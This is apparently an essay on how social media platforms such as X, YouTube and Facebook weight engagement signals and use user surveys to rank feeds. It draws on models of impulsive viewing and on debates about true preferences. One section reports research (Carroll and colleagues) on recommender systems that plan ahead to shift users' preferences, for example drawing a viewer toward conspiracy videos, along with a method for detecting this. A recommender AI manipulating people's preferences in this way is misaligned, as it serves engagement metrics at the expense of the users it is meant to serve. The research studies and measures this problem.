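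A weight in X's formula therefore reflects how much X values an action and also compensates for how rare the action is, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out. The published weights don't separate these two effects. Muting an author carries almost twice the penalty of blocking one, which might mean that X considers a mute the worse sign, or only that its model gives mutes lower probabilities. Someone inside the company could find out by multiplying each weight by the average prediction for that action. They could also check how much each term varies between candidates. If one term accounts for most of the difference in scores, the feed is in effect ranked by that action, even if the weights look balanced.

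Only the ratios between weights affect the order of a feed, since doubling every weight would leave it unchanged. X often changes its weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick recorded four increases in the penalty for "Not interested", from 43.2 in August 2026 to 55.72 in December. These increases alone don't show a growing effort to spare users unwanted posts, because the weight on a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty therefore fell from about 86 times the weight on a like to about 79 times. The weight on copying a link stayed at 20, so the penalty rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times that weight.

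The role of viewing time has also changed. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter did not seem to predict passive behaviour such as pausing over a post, because people stare at trashy content that they would never repost. The formula made only a small exception, giving some credit for watching half of a video and for opening a conversation and staying two minutes. By August 2026, X's formula added 0.004 for each second that a viewer was predicted to spend on a post, so a predicted 125 seconds counted as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick reports that by December the formula included a term for finishing videos longer than 30 seconds, but its weight was zero, so it did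 not yet affect anyone's feed.

### Adjustments after the sum

Phoenix scores each post independently of the other candidates, so X can store a score and reuse it if the user refreshes the feed within three minutes. But the sum doesn't account for repetition, so eight posts by a user's favourite author could all score highly and fill the screen.

X corrects for this afterwards. An author's highest-scoring post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth 34%, with a minimum of 25%. X also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. It may lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place, so new authors get some viewers. Finally, it rearranges the list to keep similar posts apart. Like the weights, these rules reflect value judgements, and an auditor who examined only the weighted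 sum would miss them.

When two users follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. According to JOPR, this favours friends' posts that the viewer is likely to answer, and does little for those the viewer would read without replying.

A large weight on an action also gives people who post a reason to provoke it. In November 2026 X introduced labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, predicted replies to a post with that label do not count towards its rank. Mick could not confirm that the rule was active, because one switch is missing from the public code. If it is active, X has decided that a reply means less when the post pushed for it, a difference that the predicted probability of a reply cannot show.

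### Who sets the weights, and against what

A ranking team usually sets the weights, but it has to show that a change improves a measure that other people in the company have chosen. The four meanings of "maximise" that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish form a hierarchy, from the company's goals down to the ranking formula.

| Level | What it governs | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goals | What the whole company or a team aims for | Daily active users, revenue, how often people see posts that break the rules |
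| Holdout goals | What a team must achieve over 6 to 12 months, compared with users who did not get its changes | Change in daily active users, posts viewed or quality |
| Launch tests | Whether one change goes live after 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, posts viewed or quality |
| Ranking formula | Which post a user sees next | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality |

Suppose a company wants more people to open its app every day. Its ranking team suspects that conversations bring people back, so it raises the weight on comments. A two-week test is too short to show much change in daily use, so the team looks at the number of comments instead, sees that it rose, and launches the change. Six months later, a comparison with the holdout group shows no gain in daily users. Everyone did their job, but they judged the change by the number of comments just after changing the formula to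 favour comments.

The objective at each level is a proxy for the one above it, and errors can enter at every step. Someone who wants to know what a feed optimises should therefore ask for the objective at all four levels. A company can truthfully say that it aims to satisfy users while judging launches by clicks. It can also add predicted survey answers to the ranking formula, then remove them because time spent fell in a test. If the upper levels don't include a measure of what users want on reflection, the company will keep a weight that serves it only as long as other metrics don't suffer.

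### Why the best weights are hard to find

Many platforms want the weights that bring the most users back over the long run. Cunningham and colleagues call choosing these weights a challenging statistical problem and found no consensus on how to solve it.

One way to choose the weights is to run A/B tests of different combinations and see which groups of users keep returning. Effects on retention are small and slow to appear, so each group has to be large and each test long. There are also too many combinations to test more than a small fraction of them. With 15 actions and only three possible weights for each, there are more than 14 million, and real formulas often have hundreds of further terms, some of which change the weights according to the circumstances.

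Engineers can instead study existing records to see which actions tend to come before a return visit. These estimates are more precise because there is far more data, but they may be wrong. People who comment a lot come back more often, perhaps because they have friends on the app and would have returned anyway. If so, showing other users posts that attract comments might not make them return more often. Engineers can compare users who are alike in age, country and past activity, but they can't correct for differences they did not record.

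Without good estimates, platforms rely partly on experience. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise tended to agree that actions which take more time, effort or intention better predict whether a user will return. They ranked a long comment above a short one, a repost with added text above a bare repost, and a bookmark or a follow above actions that show less intent. This would justify giving replies a higher weight than likes. But the generalisation is about retention, and anger can also lead a user to write a long comment.

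### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its recommendations to get people to click. A click happens before the viewer has seen the video, so it mostly measures the appeal of the title and thumbnail. In a blog post on its recommendation system, YouTube gives the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on a video that seems to show the highlights, but find a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The system counted that click as a success, and counted another when the viewer clicked on a second video to try again.

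In 2012 YouTube began to maximise a combination of clicks and watch time. Videos with misleading thumbnails then gained little in the ranking, because viewers left as soon as they discovered the trick. Views immediately fell by 20%, according to YouTube's blog post. YouTube kept the change, and Cunningham and colleagues cite its report that retention rose over the long term. This evidence comes from the company itself, but it fits the workshop's view that the time people spend on an item is a better predictor of their return than a click.

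YouTube also made watch time a company-wide goal. John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* describes how it set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, and reached it. Using watch time as both the company's goal and part of the ranking formula made it easy for teams to agree on what to build, but hard to notice hours that viewers wished they had spent differently. YouTube later added predictions of survey answers to its ranking because watch time did not show whether people were satisfied.

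### Facebook and "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook was worried that its users were watching more video and posting, commenting and sharing less. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" between people, especially friends and family. He cited research suggesting that people's well-being benefits from contact with people they care about, but may not benefit from passive reading and watching. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

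In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reporters Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz used leaked company documents to describe how Facebook had turned this aim into a point system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a share without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook also adjusted the points for how close the two people were. The points measured how much people interacted, not whether the exchange was meaningful, so a long argument under a news story could score higher than a kind comment from a relative.

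Publishers and politicians noticed the change. Facebook's own researchers reported in 2019 that political parties in Europe said it had pushed them towards more negative posts. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. This is the party's own estimate, and parties have other reasons to attack each other, but it shows that the people supplying the content believed the weights rewarded anger.

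Facebook staff found that they could reduce the spread of false and divisive posts by removing a term from the ranking score that predicted how far a post would travel through chains of shares. The company removed it for political and health posts. According to an internal memo that the Journal quoted, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions". By then the phrase referred to the points total, so the change was judged by its effect on that total even though it might have served the original aim.

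Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in 2021 that Facebook had at first counted every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes. It lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. Company data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity on Facebook did not fall.

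Cunningham and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook stopped giving any weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. A predicted comment could then raise a holiday photo in the feed but not a post about an election. Two other platforms represented at their workshop also ranked political and health posts by different rules from other posts.

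## Judging when behaviour is a poor guide to what users want

Changing the weights makes some kinds of behaviour count for more than others, but no set of weights helps if people often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a party host. A guest empties a bowl of crisps and the host refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would move it out of reach. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but the host sees an empty bowl in both cases.

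Their mathematical model of this problem assumes that the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in the model comes from misreading behaviour, not from seeking advertising revenue.

### Two selves in one session

Kleinberg and colleagues model each viewer as having an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the viewer goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may prolong the session. The model counts only the reflective self's benefit as the viewer's welfare.

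Four numbers describe a session:

- **Moreishness (p)** is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive self.
- **Span (q)** is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self still wants more.
- **Value (v)** is the average benefit of a video that the reflective self wants.
- **The outside option (W)** is the benefit of spending the same time on something else, such as sleep.

The first part of the session, while the reflective self is still interested, lasts 1/(1 − q) videos on average. If q is 0.8, the reflective self has a 1-in-5 chance of losing interest after each video, so it wants five videos on average. Each video in this part brings a net benefit of v − W.

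In the second part, the reflective self has had enough, but the viewer can't leave until a video fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) videos on average. Each costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two parts gives:

expected videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the viewer doesn't open the app, so session length and benefit are both zero. As long as the viewer keeps opening the app, a higher p makes sessions longer and the benefit smaller. A higher q increases both if a video is worth more than the alternative.

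### Crisps and salad

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a video is worth 2 and the alternative is worth 1. The viewer wants five videos, and the feed is not moreish at first. The platform can then make its videos more moreish, like crisps, or show the viewer more of what they want to see, like salad.

| Feed | p | q | Videos wanted | Extra videos | Total watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
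| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Crisps | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| More moreish crisps | 0.75 | 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Salad | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The last two feeds both lengthen the session from five videos to eight. The salad feed raises the viewer's benefit from 5 to 8, while the crisps feed lowers it to 2. An A/B test that measured only session length would show the same result for both.

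If the platform makes the feed even more moreish, sessions keep growing until they reach ten videos and the benefit to the viewer falls to zero. Beyond that point, the viewer stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only moreishness varies, the feed with the longest sessions always leaves the viewer with no benefit. This could explain why some heavy users delete their accounts without cutting down first.

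Viewers can still benefit from moreishness if it comes with better videos. Suppose that raising p to 0.5 also raises the value of each video from 2 to 2.4. The five wanted videos bring a net benefit of 7, the extra video reduces that by 1, and the viewer ends up with 6 instead of 5. A platform that removed everything moreish would make this viewer worse off.

Maximising viewing can also harm someone who has no trouble stopping. Suppose a viewer wants to fix a dripping tap, and we subtract 1 from the value of each video for the time it takes. Two clear videos worth 5 each would bring a net benefit of 8, while a series of ten padded ones worth 1.5 each would bring only 5. A platform that maximised viewing would choose the series. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the feed with the longest sessions is not the best one for the viewer, it is either more moreish than the best feed or has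 both a longer span and a lower value.

It follows that engagement is a good guide if no available feed is very moreish and all offer videos of similar value. Suppose p never exceeds a, and value never differs from some typical level v₀ by more than b. The benefit lost by maximising engagement is then at most:

2b × (videos watched on the best feed) + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

If p is at most 0.1 and every feed's videos are worth 2, the loss is at most 0.22, about a ninth of the value of one video. If value can differ by 0.1 in either direction and the best session has eight videos, the limit on the loss rises to 1.83. Small differences in value therefore matter a lot when sessions are long.

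### What a designer should look for

A platform can't separate moreishness from span by looking at session length alone, but it can gather other evidence, for example by asking people how much they meant to watch. If they wanted five videos and watched eight, the three extra videos imply that p is 0.75, because 0.75/0.25 = 3. The platform should not aim only to minimise unwanted viewing, because people who never open the app also have no unwanted viewing.

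It can also compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. In the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is higher than q, and eventually rises if q is higher. A rise followed by a fall suggests that the videos are valuable but hard to stop watching.

How users respond to changes in the app gives further clues. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect on whether to stay, so if many leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Another warning sign is that sessions get longer while fewer people open the app.

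The more thumbnails a page shows, the more likely it is that at least one will catch the impulsive self. If each has a 10% chance, the chance for a page of ten is 65%. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the number of choices that maximises viewing tends to be larger than the number that is best for the viewer, though they also constructed a case where it is smaller.

The model shows what could happen, but Kleinberg and colleagues did not test it on a real feed. They also assume that people can accurately predict how much they will benefit from a visit. The woman who opened an app for five minutes and stayed for an hour could not. Someone who makes that mistake every night will keep opening an app that leaves her worse off, and the platform will count her as satisfied.

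### Fast choices and biased feeds

If quick reactions are a worse guide than slow ones, algorithms that learn from quick reactions should make more mistakes. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on people's tendency to favour their own group, a bias many would not endorse. They expected the bias to be stronger when people choose automatically, and expected algorithms that learn from those choices to copy it.

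In their first experiment, 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested a race and a gender. Some participants had 15 minutes to choose, while others had five and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rushed group was 3.1 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. For the group with more time, the gap was 1.4 points. The researchers then trained one algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the rest, while the other ranked them about one place higher.

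A second experiment, with 753 white men, gave weaker support. The gap was 0.5 points for rushed participants and 0.8 for the rest, and neither was statistically significant. The algorithms still ranked the participants' own group higher, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after slower ones. Agan and colleagues argue that an algorithm can reveal a small bias by averaging out the random variation in individual choices. They may be right, but the experiment did not show that rushing made the participants themselves more biased.

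They then studied Facebook's News Feed, which learns from how people react to friends' posts, often while scrolling quickly, and People You May Know, which suggests new friends. Users in a survey of 300 said they thought more carefully about adding a friend than about reacting to a post. The researchers had 662 US users share their screens, recorded the first 60 posts in each user's feed, and asked how much the user wanted to see each post from another person. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, News Feed placed those from friends of the user's own race 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no such difference in friend suggestions.

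A smaller study in India, with 200 participants, compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed placed posts from friends of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher. Friend suggestions again showed no detectable difference, though the sample was too small to rule out one of up to 0.84 places.

Participants did not seem to want this. In the United States, they gave similar ratings to posts from their own group and from others. The researchers had not told them that the study was about race, and none of the 50 people asked to guess its purpose mentioned race, so it is less likely that participants were hiding a bias.

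The comparison doesn't prove that speed caused the difference. News Feed and friend suggestions do different jobs and probably use different data. The researchers also asked different questions about them. For friend suggestions, they asked how familiar the person was rather than how much the user wanted to see them. News Feed still showed the preference when they looked only at posts from people outside the family, but close friendships could explain part of it. A separate audit of Twitter produced a contrary finding on in-groups, so the pattern may not hold on other platforms.

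Agan and colleagues suggest that platforms measure how automatic each action is, then look for content that gets many quick actions but few slow ones, or the reverse. If people often pause on a kind of post but rarely comment on it, the pauses may overstate its value. But people may pause over a friend's sad news and not know what to write, so a platform would need to check such cases against what users say.

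### Whether the reflective self should win

These studies treat slower judgements as closer to what people really want. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) dispute that assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise a branch of economics that treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and tries to work out what people would have chosen without those mistakes. In their view, this approach assumes that a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside a psychological shell, and psychologists have no evidence of such an agent.

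In one experiment, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. When they chose seems irrelevant to what they should eat a week later, but the experiment doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

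Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who takes cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when fruit is there. Even with perfect information, intelligence and self-control, Joe might find no decisive reason to prefer one. He would know how each option would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but he could still take whichever was in front without error. Similarly, a viewer who watches comedy when it comes first and science when that comes first may have no hidden preference that a recommender system could learn.

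Infante and colleagues see no reason to assume that deliberate thinking can produce a complete and consistent set of preferences on its own. They point out that automatic thinking evolved first and can guide action by itself, while deliberate thinking came later and may mainly help with difficult cases.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what matters most to a person without imagining an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and deeply regrets eating sweets, we can reasonably conclude that he would rather have fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answered that regret depends on context too. Joe regrets eating the cake when he looks at his waistline in the mirror. But if he had been hungry in the cafeteria and unable to afford the cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit.

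This matters for surveys because a question about screen time makes users self-conscious. Someone who asks for documentaries may be describing the person they would like to be, or giving the answer they think will impress the researcher. Describing the person they would like to be could still express a reflective preference, since people care about who they become. But even after thinking it over, they might not want a documentary at the end of a hard day.

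Other replies are meant to work without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defines corrected preferences by whether they are consistent with one another, not by the mental process that produced them. This avoids the psychological objection, but consistency alone often can't settle a conflict. A viewer who wants both to sleep at midnight and to keep watching could become consistent by giving up either wish.

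Thoma (2021) defends a choice-based method by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It sets aside choices that people made when they could not pay attention or process information properly. Among the remaining choices, it accepts a preference that stays the same in different circumstances and draws no conclusion if the preference changes. On a feed, this would mean trusting a user's preference for cookery over gossip if it held at noon and at midnight, with autoplay on and off. The method is cautious, but it may not determine whether users want the late-night viewing that matters most.

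Another worry is paternalism. A company that replaces the videos people choose with ones it thinks they would endorse is putting its own judgement in place of theirs, even if it says it is serving their true selves. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that some influence is unavoidable, because a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter. A feed also has to put something first, which justifies choosing the order with care but not claiming to know the user's real wishes. Sugden's alternative is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people to choose, without trying to find preferences behind their choices. Bernheim (2021), in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics*, answers Sugden's criticisms and argues that this alternative has its own limitations.

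The critique makes it harder to claim that a survey reveals someone's true self, but it doesn't make watch time a better measure, because what people watch also depends on the hour, the order of the videos and how tired they are. Infante and colleagues accept that a professional may need to resolve inconsistencies in someone's preferences to make a decision, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a hidden truth about that person. A platform can therefore give more weight to considered answers, but it should present this as a design choice and be ready to defend it.

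### When the feed changes the preference

So far, the viewer's preferences have stayed fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study systems that can change them. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy videos, but watching some makes him a conspiracy theorist who wants more. He rates the first video −100 and each later one +100, so three videos total +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each counted as he gives it, will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans more than two steps ahead.

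Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but the system would then never help him change them. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either encouraged influence that people might not want or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable option. Mathematics alone can't determine which preferences should count, because the numbers in Bob's example could also describe someone who dislikes piano practice at first and later loves it.

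Platforms might at least detect such changes before launching a new feed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a method with three steps:

1. Train a model on records of what the platform showed people and what they chose, so that it learns to estimate their preferences and how those change.
2. Use the model to simulate how preferences would develop under the new feed.
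3. Compare the result with changes that seem relatively safe. One comparison assumes that preferences stay as they were. The other simulates how they would change if the feed showed random items.

The platform can then penalise a feed for moving preferences far from these two comparisons. Carroll and colleagues tried this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the results when they used those true preferences. A higher score means users would value their choices more.

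| Feed | Score by users' preferences at the time | Score by their original preferences | Score by preferences under a random feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next response | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead to maximise engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The feed that planned ahead scored best when judged by users' current preferences and worst by the other two standards, because it had shifted their preferences towards ones that were easier to satisfy. A platform that measured only engagement would have chosen this feed. The feed that maximised only the next response also shifted preferences, but less, so avoiding long-term planning would not remove the problem.

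In practice a platform would have to estimate preferences. When the researchers did this, their estimates overrated the manipulative feed, giving it a total of 8.91 instead of 6.33. That feed still ranked below the one with the penalty, so the method correctly identified it as worse but misjudged the size of the problem.

The method can show that one feed would probably change people more than another, but not whether the change is bad. It would flag a feed that introduced someone to chess as readily as one that drew them into conspiracy theories. Seeing random items is also different from having no feed. The method needs an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and it measures what people are inclined to choose at the moment, not their long-term goals. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so their results don't show how often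 real feeds manipulate people.

### When to trust behaviour

Behaviour is a reasonable guide to what users want when:

- People watch for about as long when the app offers breaks or turns autoplay off.
- They watch more because they want more, and not because the feed takes longer to give them what they came for.
- They had time to think before acting, and the action took some effort.
- Their choices stay much the same at different times of day and when the order of the videos changes.
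- Changes that increase engagement also improve users' own ratings, both during a session and later.
- Similar users on a different feed develop similar preferences, which makes it less likely that the feed created them.

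## Asking users about single posts and videos

A platform can ask users what they think of their feed and check whether their behaviour matches. The usual method is an item-level survey, which asks about one post or video. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues summarise already used such surveys.

Survey answers can show why someone pressed a button. A person who likes a photograph of a singer at the Grammys may like the singer, the awards or the dress. Answers can also contradict behaviour. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Because the platform surveys users at random, a few very active users, or a group that agrees to press the same button, have less influence over surveys than over likes or reports.

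### What to ask

YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Facebook began asking "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019, according to *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021). *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explained that Facebook used the answers to rank links in May 2019 and announced in August that it would do the same for photos and videos. In 2020 Facebook also asked whether posts were good or bad for the world. On Reels, it has asked how well a video matches the viewer's interests, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a ranking model trained on the answers.

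| Question | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "What did you think of this video?" (YouTube) | Satisfaction with the video | What else the viewer could have done, and whether the video is true |
| "Is this post worth your time?" (Facebook) | Value compared with the time spent | The difference between barely and very worthwhile |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" (Facebook Reels) | Fit with the viewer's tastes | Whether the video is any good, and whether the viewer wants to have that interest |
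| "Is this post good for the world?" (Facebook) | The viewer's opinion of its effect on others | Whether the viewer wants to see it |

When a viewer gives a video a low rating, YouTube asks what was wrong, and after a high rating it asks whether the video was, for example, inspirational or meaningful. It counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives four or five stars. YouTube acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, so it relies on separate assessments of accuracy, which can override the ratings.

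Asking whether a video was "worth your time" makes users consider the time they spent watching, so it comes closer to measuring regret than a star rating does. But someone waiting for a bus would say yes to nearly any 15-second clip. The question also covers only one clip at a time. The woman who meant to watch for five minutes could have said yes to every clip in her hour and still wished she had gone to bed. Platforms need other questions for experiences that build up. Meta's surveys, for example, asked people about bullying and other bad experiences from the previous week.

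Asking users whether a post matches their interests can give a high score to something they would rather not care about. The woman who watched celebrities quarrel would have to say that the clip matched her interests, although she wished it didn't. Asking whether a post is good for the world can give a low score to things people want to see, such as a cousin's holiday photographs.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, compared answers to two of these questions, "worth your time" and interest, with answers about whether people would return for similar posts. Meta collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. For topics such as learning and DIY, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.69 with "worth your time" and 0.55 with interest, where 1 would mean that the answers rose and fell exactly together. For topics such as celebrities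 and fashion, the correlations were 0.51 with "worth your time" and 0.65 with interest. People seem to come back to instructional videos because they are useful and to celebrity videos because they like the subject, so a platform that replaced one question with the other would probably favour different topics.

Some questions are meant to find unwanted videos. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a TikTok survey that asks users whether a video is suitable for the platform. Those who answer "no" or "only for 18+" see a second page of possible reasons, for example that the video is hateful, sexually suggestive or uninteresting. The reasons help because a hateful video and a boring one call for different responses.

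### Whom to ask

A platform can choose whom to survey by sampling users or by sampling views. If it attaches a survey to one view in every 10,000, someone who watches 200 videos a day is 20 times as likely to get one as someone who watches 10. The results describe the average view, which suits a model that scores individual views. They don't support a claim such as "80% of our users are satisfied", because heavy users are overrepresented.

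The same problem can arise when a platform samples people. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) describes how LinkedIn sampled members active in one month to study everyone active over six months, and notes that this over-represents the more active members. Bakhshi and colleagues sampled active and less active users separately to account for differences in activity.

### When to ask, and whether to include skipped videos

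Meta showed its survey right after the video, with a thumbnail people could replay, so that they would remember what they were rating. Google researchers describe a system that instead asks about something from a user's recent history. Facebook's "worth your time" answers also mostly came outside the immediate reaction to a post, which Gupta presents as an advantage.

The best time to ask depends on what the platform wants to measure. By the next morning, viewers know the downsides of the evening's viewing, but few could recall one 20-second clip among the 90 or so that a typical TikTok user watches in a day. Later questions are therefore better suited to long videos or whole sessions.

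Engineers also have to decide whether to ask about videos that people skip. Suppose a feed shows someone 100 videos. She skips 40 almost at once and would call 4 of those satisfying. She watches the other 60 and finds 48 satisfying. A survey of only the videos she watched would show an 80% satisfaction rate, while a survey of all 100 would show 52%.

Kuaishou surveys people about a video only after they have watched seven seconds or half of it, so that the answer reflects a real viewing, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). Meta's surveys could appear after any video, including a skipped one. A person who saw one second of a video can't judge it well, but a model that learns only from surveys about watched videos has no answers about the kind people reject. Leaving out skipped videos can also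 make a worse feed look better. If a change filled the feed with videos that nearly everyone skipped, the few videos that people still watched might get excellent ratings.

### Which scale to use

Staff from several platforms told the workshop that it is hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. If almost every video gets a 4 or 5, the survey can't distinguish a decent video from a memorable one. In 2018 YouTube used a scale with more positive options: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Only one of the five answers is negative, so the share of videos rated "good" or better on this scale isn't comparable to the share that gets four or five stars on another.

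Meta's later version of "worth your time" also offered graded answers, from "completely" through "somewhat" to "not at all". This partly solves the low-bar problem if engineers keep the grades when they use the answers. They often reduce a scale to yes or no, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose five people give one video 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3 stars, and five others give a second video 4 stars each. The first video has the higher average, 4.2 against 4.0. If videos are ranked by their share of ratings with four or five stars, the second ranks higher, with 100% against 60%.

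Without a middle option, people who have no opinion have to guess or close the survey. TikTok's satisfaction survey includes "Neither like nor dislike it", and Kuaishou's includes "Uncertain". Meta randomized the order of the answers because some people tend to choose whatever comes first.

Surveys can also ask people to compare posts instead of rating them. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes a survey in which people chose between a viral post and another post. If enough of them preferred the other post, Facebook could lower the viral one in the feed. Even someone who gives everything five stars has to choose, but people may prefer one post without wanting to see either.

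### How wording changes the answers

Workshop participants often got clearly different answers to "Does this post make you angry?" than to "Do you think this post would make people angry?" The same was true of "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" Survey researchers have long used indirect questions because people who may not want to admit to a reaction that makes them look bad, such as anger at a post, may be willing to say that others would react that way.

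But answers to an indirect question also reflect users' guesses about strangers. Someone may read a post about immigration calmly and predict that it would make other people furious. A platform that ranked posts lower because of that answer would be acting on users' beliefs about one another, which may be wrong.

Interviews can show whether people understand a question as its designers intended. Before Meta used its question about returning, researchers asked eight people in the United States to think aloud while answering it. The researchers also asked what the question meant, which video each person had in mind, how they chose a rating and whether the options were easy to use. Seven of the eight could reliably tell the question apart from those about interests and time. The interviews were a sensible way to catch confusing wording, but they couldn't show how people in the other countries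 understood the translations.

Cunningham (2023) writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that platforms also often choose a question's wording by trying several versions and comparing the answers with internal measures of quality and of sensitive material, such as hate speech. In his experience, answers to most questions about quality correlate positively with engagement and often negatively with objective quality. For example, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". He reports that a Facebook prompt asking whether people would like to see more posts like one they had seen worked better, apparently improving both retention and many measures of quality.

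### Two Facebook questions in 2020

In 2020 Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey when ranking political posts. Over a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cunningham remarks that people often find misinformation worth their time, but the predictions could still reduce views of it by favouring it less than the rest of the ranking score did. The test was short and did not measure whether people were happier with their feeds. Facebook also changed the weights for political posts in 2021, so the same addition might have had less effect a year later.

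Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". In 2020, its staff found that people were more likely to rate posts with very high reach "bad for the world", especially those in the top 1% or 2%. This doesn't show that reach made posts worse, or that the people who saw them wished they hadn't.

Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that Facebook staff then trained a model to predict which posts people would call "bad for the world" and lowered those posts in the feed. Objectionable posts became less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. The team next tried lowering a larger set of posts by a smaller amount. This left more objectionable posts in feeds but did not reduce visits, and Facebook approved it. A spokesman said the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect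 on time spent.

Facebook may not have asked this question to learn what users thought. Cunningham and colleagues report that former employees have claimed the company chose it because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. An internal document from 2020 describes the question as a way to support models that rank unwanted posts lower. Cunningham adds that managers told News Feed engineers that year to avoid words such as "quality" and "trust" and to speak only of user preferences. A survey let Facebook say that it was following its users' judgement when it ranked a post lower, which was less controversial than saying that it had made the judgement itself.

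If this account is right, the agreement between the survey and the misinformation measures is weak evidence that users object to misinformation, since Facebook chose the survey question because its results matched those measures. Users did give those answers, and reducing misinformation may have been a good aim. But an auditor of such a survey should ask which other wordings the platform tried and how people answered them.

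### Correcting for people who don't answer

Most people ignore surveys. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a 2020 paper by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google, reports a response rate of about 2%. At LinkedIn the rate was about 0.6%, and members who were actively looking for jobs answered more often than others and gave very different answers. Such differences between people who answer and people who don't cause an error called non-response bias.

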